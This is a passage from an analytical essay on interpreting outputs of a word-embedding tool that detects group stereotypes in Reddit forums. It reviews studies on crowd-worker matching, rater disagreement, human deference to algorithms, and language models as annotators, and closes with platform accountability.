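The rules also contain value judgements. On r/atheism, a platform has to decide whether harsh criticism of Islam is acceptable and when it becomes hostility to Muslims. On r/dating_advice, a rule that penalised forums for negative words about a group could punish people for asking for help with an abusive partner. Closing r/atheism, a community of about 2.5 million people, would also silence members who had never written about Islam.

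Using the tool in this way could also change what it finds. Ferrer and colleagues quote Victor Hugo's remark that slang changes as soon as outsiders understand it. If members of a forum learn that moderators are watching for *plate*, they can switch to another word within days. A discovery tool handles this better than a fixed list of banned words because it can pick up the replacement. However, it can do so only after people have used the new word often enough for the program to learn a vector for it.

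Platforms have good reason to use such a tool to decide where to look. If they then close a forum, they should be able to point to comments that break a published rule, because its members can't answer a charge that rests only on a cosine similarity.

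## Who should interpret the output, and how reliably

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues write that people should use their tool with "a human in the loop". They have social scientists, industry experts and platform administrators in mind. But they didn't test whether people who look at the tool's charts reach correct conclusions, or even the same ones. The phrase also covers several jobs, and few people would be good at all of them.

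### Four jobs

| Job | What it requires | Example from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the group words | Knowing how the community refers to each group, and how embeddings work | *Ayatollah* may pull the Islam average towards politics |
| Naming the clusters | Knowing the community's slang | A *unicorn* is an ideal woman who doesn't exist |
| Judging what the words mean in use | Reading comments carefully and looking for counterexamples | *Abusive* may describe one boyfriend or all men |
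| Deciding what to do | Knowing the platform's rules and having the authority to act | Whether to warn a forum, close it or leave it alone |

Whoever chooses the group words also decides whom the study covers. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues compare women with men, and acknowledge that people increasingly consider gender fluid rather than binary. Even a careful reader can't make up for this omission, because the tool produces no clusters for people whom neither word list covers.

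Members of a community are probably the best people to name its clusters. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Its members use "roping" to mean suicide and "going ER" to mean committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. The Reddit tool would list "ER" as *er*, which an outsider would take for a hesitation.

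But members also have a stake in whether their language is judged biased. Someone from r/TheRedPill could explain accurately what *plate* means and then insist that it's only a joke. The women the word describes might disagree, and few of them are likely to be on the forum.

Social scientists know how to sample comments and test an interpretation, but they can also see what they expect to see. For example, researchers took *omar* to mean a particular militant without citing a comment. Moderators know the rules and the forum's history, but most Reddit moderators are volunteers who belong to the forum they moderate, so r/TheRedPill's moderators are unlikely to be neutral. A platform's staff are more independent but may not know the slang.

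Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, are the easiest to hire in large numbers. They can help show which associations the general public recognises, but most of them wouldn't know the specialised sense of a word like *plate*.

### Matching words to names without seeing the answer

Swinger and colleagues tested how people interpret their program's output. The program had linked sets of three words to 12 groups of first names. For example, it linked *tortillas, salsa, tequila* to the group containing Miguel. To find out whether these associations match stereotypes that people in the United States would recognise, they hired American crowd workers and asked them about society's stereotypes rather than their own beliefs.

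Swinger and colleagues avoided the simplest method, showing workers an association and asking whether it was a stereotype, because people can justify almost any pairing once they have seen it. Their example is the colour red, which somebody could find a reason to associate with nearly any group. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting an idea one already has in mind.

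The researchers instead hid the program's answers from the workers. Each worker saw the sets of three words from one category, along with five names from each group of names, and had to match the sets to the groups. In one case, workers had to choose among eight groups for *registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman*. Half of the groups were mostly female, so knowing that the words suggest women wasn't enough to pick out the program's answer. Workers most often chose *Janice, Jeanette, Lenna, Mattie, Marylynn*, as the program had.

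At least 18 workers did each matching task. The researchers used the 12 highest-ranked categories from each of three embeddings: Google News, GloVe and fastText, which was trained on 600 billion words of web text. Each association then received 13 to 15 ratings of how offensive it was, from 1 ("politically correct, inoffensive, or just random") to 7.

| Embedding | Significant associations in all categories | Workers' most common choice agreed with the program | Workers rated offensive |
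|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

Workers chose from about eight groups on average, so chance agreement would be around 12%. Overall agreement was 65%, which is good evidence that the program finds associations people recognise. It is much more convincing than if workers had simply approved the program's answers.

GloVe had the most significant associations and the lowest agreement with crowd workers. For about half of these associations, workers most often chose a different group from the one the embedding did. Some may be accidents of the embedding, while others may be real patterns in web text that American crowd workers don't know about. The study can't separate the two, but it shows that statistical significance doesn't reliably predict whether people will recognise an association.

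The percentages are based on the workers' most common choice, which may not be a majority. With 18 workers and eight groups, four votes could be enough to win. Workers also earned a bonus for agreeing with most of the others, which encouraged them to give the answer they expected others to give. That suits a study of widely held stereotypes, but we can infer little from their answers about how many workers believed those stereotypes.

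Many workers in the pilot experiments didn't know the names, so Swinger and colleagues added an entrance test. It contained 36 names, three from each group. Someone guessing at random would place about three in the right group. Workers had to place more than half correctly, and only 37% passed.

The test makes sense, because people who have never heard the name Yael can't report a stereotype about it. But it also selected workers who already sorted names much as the program did, so the agreement figures come from a better-informed minority. A random sample of Americans would almost certainly have agreed with the program less often.

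The offensiveness ratings leave out more, because workers rated an association only if their most common choice had matched the program's. A stereotype that few Americans know could therefore never count as offensive. Swinger and colleagues don't say what total the percentages are based on. If it is all the associations in the matching study, workers rated as offensive about half of the associations they recognised in each embedding.

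A blind test would also work for the Reddit tool, with readers sorting unlabelled clusters into "women", "men" and "can't tell". Outsiders would probably place *lipsticks* correctly and do no better than chance with *plate*, even though *plate* reveals more about r/TheRedPill. The test would therefore measure whether an association is familiar to readers, not what the writers meant by it.

### Disagreement among readers

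People's judgments of whether a comment demeans somebody depend partly on their own beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for instance by asking why there is no white history month. The other ten expressed no such prejudice, but five contained swear words and five were in African American English. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes and identity.

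These are some of the correlations with how racist people found the five prejudiced posts:

| Rater's attitude | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents racial minorities | -0.57 |
| Believes hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free from censorship | -0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | -0.44 |
| Shows more empathy | 0.29 |

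The first attitude accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Some of this is unsurprising, since a person who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to see racism in a post. But a researcher could get quite different results from the same posts by hiring different raters. Conservative raters also tended to find the posts in African American English more offensive, although those posts weren't prejudiced.

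Raters' gender and race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Women rated the prejudiced posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts, though Black raters found them slightly more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). A panel balanced by gender or race could therefore still lean heavily one way because of its members' beliefs.

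In a second study, Sap and colleagues collected six ratings for each of 571 posts and again found that beliefs about race and hate speech affected the ratings. They recommend that researchers report who the raters are and look beyond a single combined label. If three readers are sure that a comment is demeaning and three are sure it isn't, the average is the same as if all six were unsure, so the average alone doesn't show whether readers disagree.

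Sap and colleagues gave their raters no definition of racism because they wanted the raters' own opinions. Clearer instructions or discussion can remove some disagreement. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) had two experts on misogynistic language judge how well a language model had explained misogynistic posts. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), started at 0.51 for Italian and 0.45 for English. After they discussed the cases they disagreed on and judged those again separately, it rose to 0.93 and 0.70.

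This probably means the two experts developed a clearer shared standard. But agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because one expert may have deferred to the other. Researchers should publish both figures.

### Deference to the machine

Even readers with no strong views about the forum may trust the tool too much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't oversee these algorithms reliably.

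Studies have repeatedly found that people defer to automated systems, even after training and instructions to check them. In London, police officers who reviewed matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. People also often overrule automated systems at the wrong times. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can even increase people's trust in wrong answers.

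In a more encouraging case that Green mentions, an evaluation found that staff at a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A discovery tool also differs from a program that scores defendants, because it doesn't recommend a decision. A researcher with a month to study r/TheRedPill has far more time to question the results than a judge with a full court list.

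One problem Green describes does apply closely to these tools. People give more weight to what an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing. The Reddit tool's charts colour clusters by sentiment, from red for negative to green for positive. A moderator in a hurry will probably look at the red clusters first and may never get to *casual*. Anyone who works only from the charts also won't look for words that the tool missed.

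Green also warns that oversight rules can shift blame from the leaders who adopt an algorithm to front-line staff with little control over it. For example, a platform moderator might have ten minutes to approve a report that r/atheism is hostile to Muslims. If badly chosen group words made the report wrong, the moderator could still be blamed for approving it.

Green would put the responsibility on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. A platform could include its moderators in any trial of the tool on forums it has already judged. Without such evidence, having a human in the loop isn't a good reason to trust decisions based on the tool.

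### Safeguards

Confirmation bias and deference are both easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. Readers should see a cluster's words and a random sample of comments before they see which group it leans towards, its semantic category or its sentiment score. For some comments, researchers can also replace words such as *women* and *men* with *people* in half of the copies. If readers judge the two versions differently, they are reacting to the group as well as to what the comment says about it. (This won't work for comments that make no sense without the group.)

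Researchers should also find out how often readers see a meaning that isn't there. They can take words that lean towards neither group, shuffle them into fake clusters of the usual size, and mix these in with the real ones. Suppose that readers find a stereotype in 24 of 40 real clusters, or 60%, but also in 8 of 20 fake ones, or 40%. Let $t$ be the share of real clusters that do express a stereotype. If readers always recognise those, and are wrong about the rest as often as they are about the fakes, then

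$$0.6 = t + 0.4(1 - t)$$

This gives $t = 1/3$, so only about 13 of the 40 real clusters would express a stereotype, rather than the 24 that readers reported. Without the fake clusters, nobody would know that 24 was too high.

Several people should read each cluster separately, including someone who knows the slang and people who disagree about the politics involved. Before they compare answers, they should write down what they think the cluster means and which comments support that reading. If they disagree, these notes show whether they understood a comment differently or only disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

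### Can a language model do the reading?

All this takes people a lot of time. The word *casual* alone occurs thousands of times in r/TheRedPill, but a language model could read every occurrence in an afternoon.

Recent models apply written instructions to texts about as consistently as people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control or uses moral rhetoric. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, separately classified 100 texts for each task. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

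| Tasks | Agreement among people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| The seven on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| The seven on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

These ranges leave out the oldest and weakest model, which did worse. The 165 crowd workers who did part of the same work agreed with the students less than the models did. Models disagreed with each other mostly on texts that divided the students, which suggests that unclear texts or instructions caused many of the disagreements. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models did nearly as well.

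The students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team might have agreed more. The tasks were also less personal than judging whether a comment demeans women.

Agreement with people may be the wrong standard. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models label 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI system, choosing from 72 labels. The people agreed with each other much more (an average Jaccard index of 0.52) than with the models (0.30). Researchers would normally conclude from this that the models had done badly.

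An education expert then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, choosing the person's answer in 265 and the model's in 250. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

For some labels, such as one for teaching English skills, the people had agreed on a reading that the expert thought too narrow. The expert approved 30% of the disputed cases where a person had used that label and 61% of those where a model had. Readers who share a background could make the same kind of mistake about a forum, and their high agreement would hide it. But the study had only one expert, and another might have agreed with the people.

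Models did worse where they had to infer an unstated purpose. For a label about adapting lessons to pupils of different abilities, the expert approved 86% of the disputed uses by humans but only 27% of those by models. Demeaning framing is often unstated too, so this weakness could matter on r/TheRedPill.

Research on abusive language is closer to what the Reddit tool's users need. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that Jaremko and colleagues found GPT-4 and Llama 3 came close to human performance at identifying implicitly abusive language. Crescenzi and colleagues tested a small 2024 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,120 implicitly misogynistic Italian Facebook comments. With English instructions, the model recognised 77% of them from the comment alone and 89% when it also had the news article's headline. When it was also given passages from two books on misogyny,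 its best result was 92%.

One of these comments concerned Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken out after her sister's murder. The commenter praised the "dignified silence" of relatives, a phrase that sounds positive, as *casual* does. Without background, the model explained the comment as a point about how the media exploit women to attract an audience. Given information about the murder and Cecchettin's public letter, it identified the real implication, that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity.

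The recognition rates are less impressive than they look, because every comment in the test was misogynistic. A model that labelled every comment misogynistic would have scored 100%. A test of whether a model is suitable for use on Reddit would also need plenty of harmless comments, including some that quote misogyny to object to it.

Context helps with slang too. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, also from 2024, to define words from the incel forum, and had sociologists who specialise in such groups check the answers. The model got 44.7% right when it had only the word and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, it got 90.3% right. This is strong evidence that a model can help name clusters, as long as researchers give it the comments, not just a list of words.

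The same model was worse at spotting which words were slang. Its best F1 score was 0.80 for the incel forum and 0.64 for Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. Adding example posts generally helped models find more of the slang but also made them flag more ordinary words as slang. In a test on coded language in Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) likewise found that the model that caught the most cases didn't have the fewest false alarms.

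Naming a cluster may be harder for models than sorting comments by a fixed set of rules. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), several models matched average human coders when they applied a given list of labels to transcripts. The best ones also gave the same label in all seven runs. But the paper cites earlier research in which models did less well when they had to come up with the themes themselves.

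Most of the evidence therefore supports using models for much of the reading, and the best current models are stronger than those in these studies. Like human readers, they need clear instructions, the surrounding comments and some knowledge of the forum.

But several models aren't as independent as several people. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on overlapping texts can agree because they share a bias. Sap and colleagues found a related problem in PerspectiveAPI, a widely used program for detecting toxic language. Its scores for posts with anti-Black content were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to other people's ratings.

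A language model's exposure to stereotypes also makes it a poor independent check on a discovery tool. If the model matches *tortillas* to Miguel, it may have learned the association from the same kind of web text as the embedding. The match would confirm that the association is common, but not that people on a particular forum use it to stereotype anyone.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest a sensible division of work. People write the instructions and test them on a small random sample. Several models then classify further texts, and people review the cases where the models disagree. For bias research, people should also check a random sample of the cases where all the models agree, since the models could share an error. They should do this without seeing the models' answers, or they may defer to the models as police officers deferred to facial recognition.

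### Deciding and answering for the decision

What a platform should allow is a question of values, so better interpretation, whether by people or models, can't settle it. A model can set out the options and predict their effects. If it also chooses between them, it applies values that somebody trained into it or wrote in its instructions, and the platform remains responsible for using those values.

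Users also need someone they can hold to account. If a platform closes r/atheism, its members should be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision, and complain about the company if the appeal is unfair. A model could help explain the decision, and might well describe the comments more accurately than a tired moderator, but it can't compensate the members, resign or answer to a court.

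A human reviewer can end up being there mainly to take the blame. To prevent this, the person who signs the decision needs enough time and authority to reject the tool's findings, and managers should answer for what that person didn't control, including the choice of group words and the decision to use the tool.
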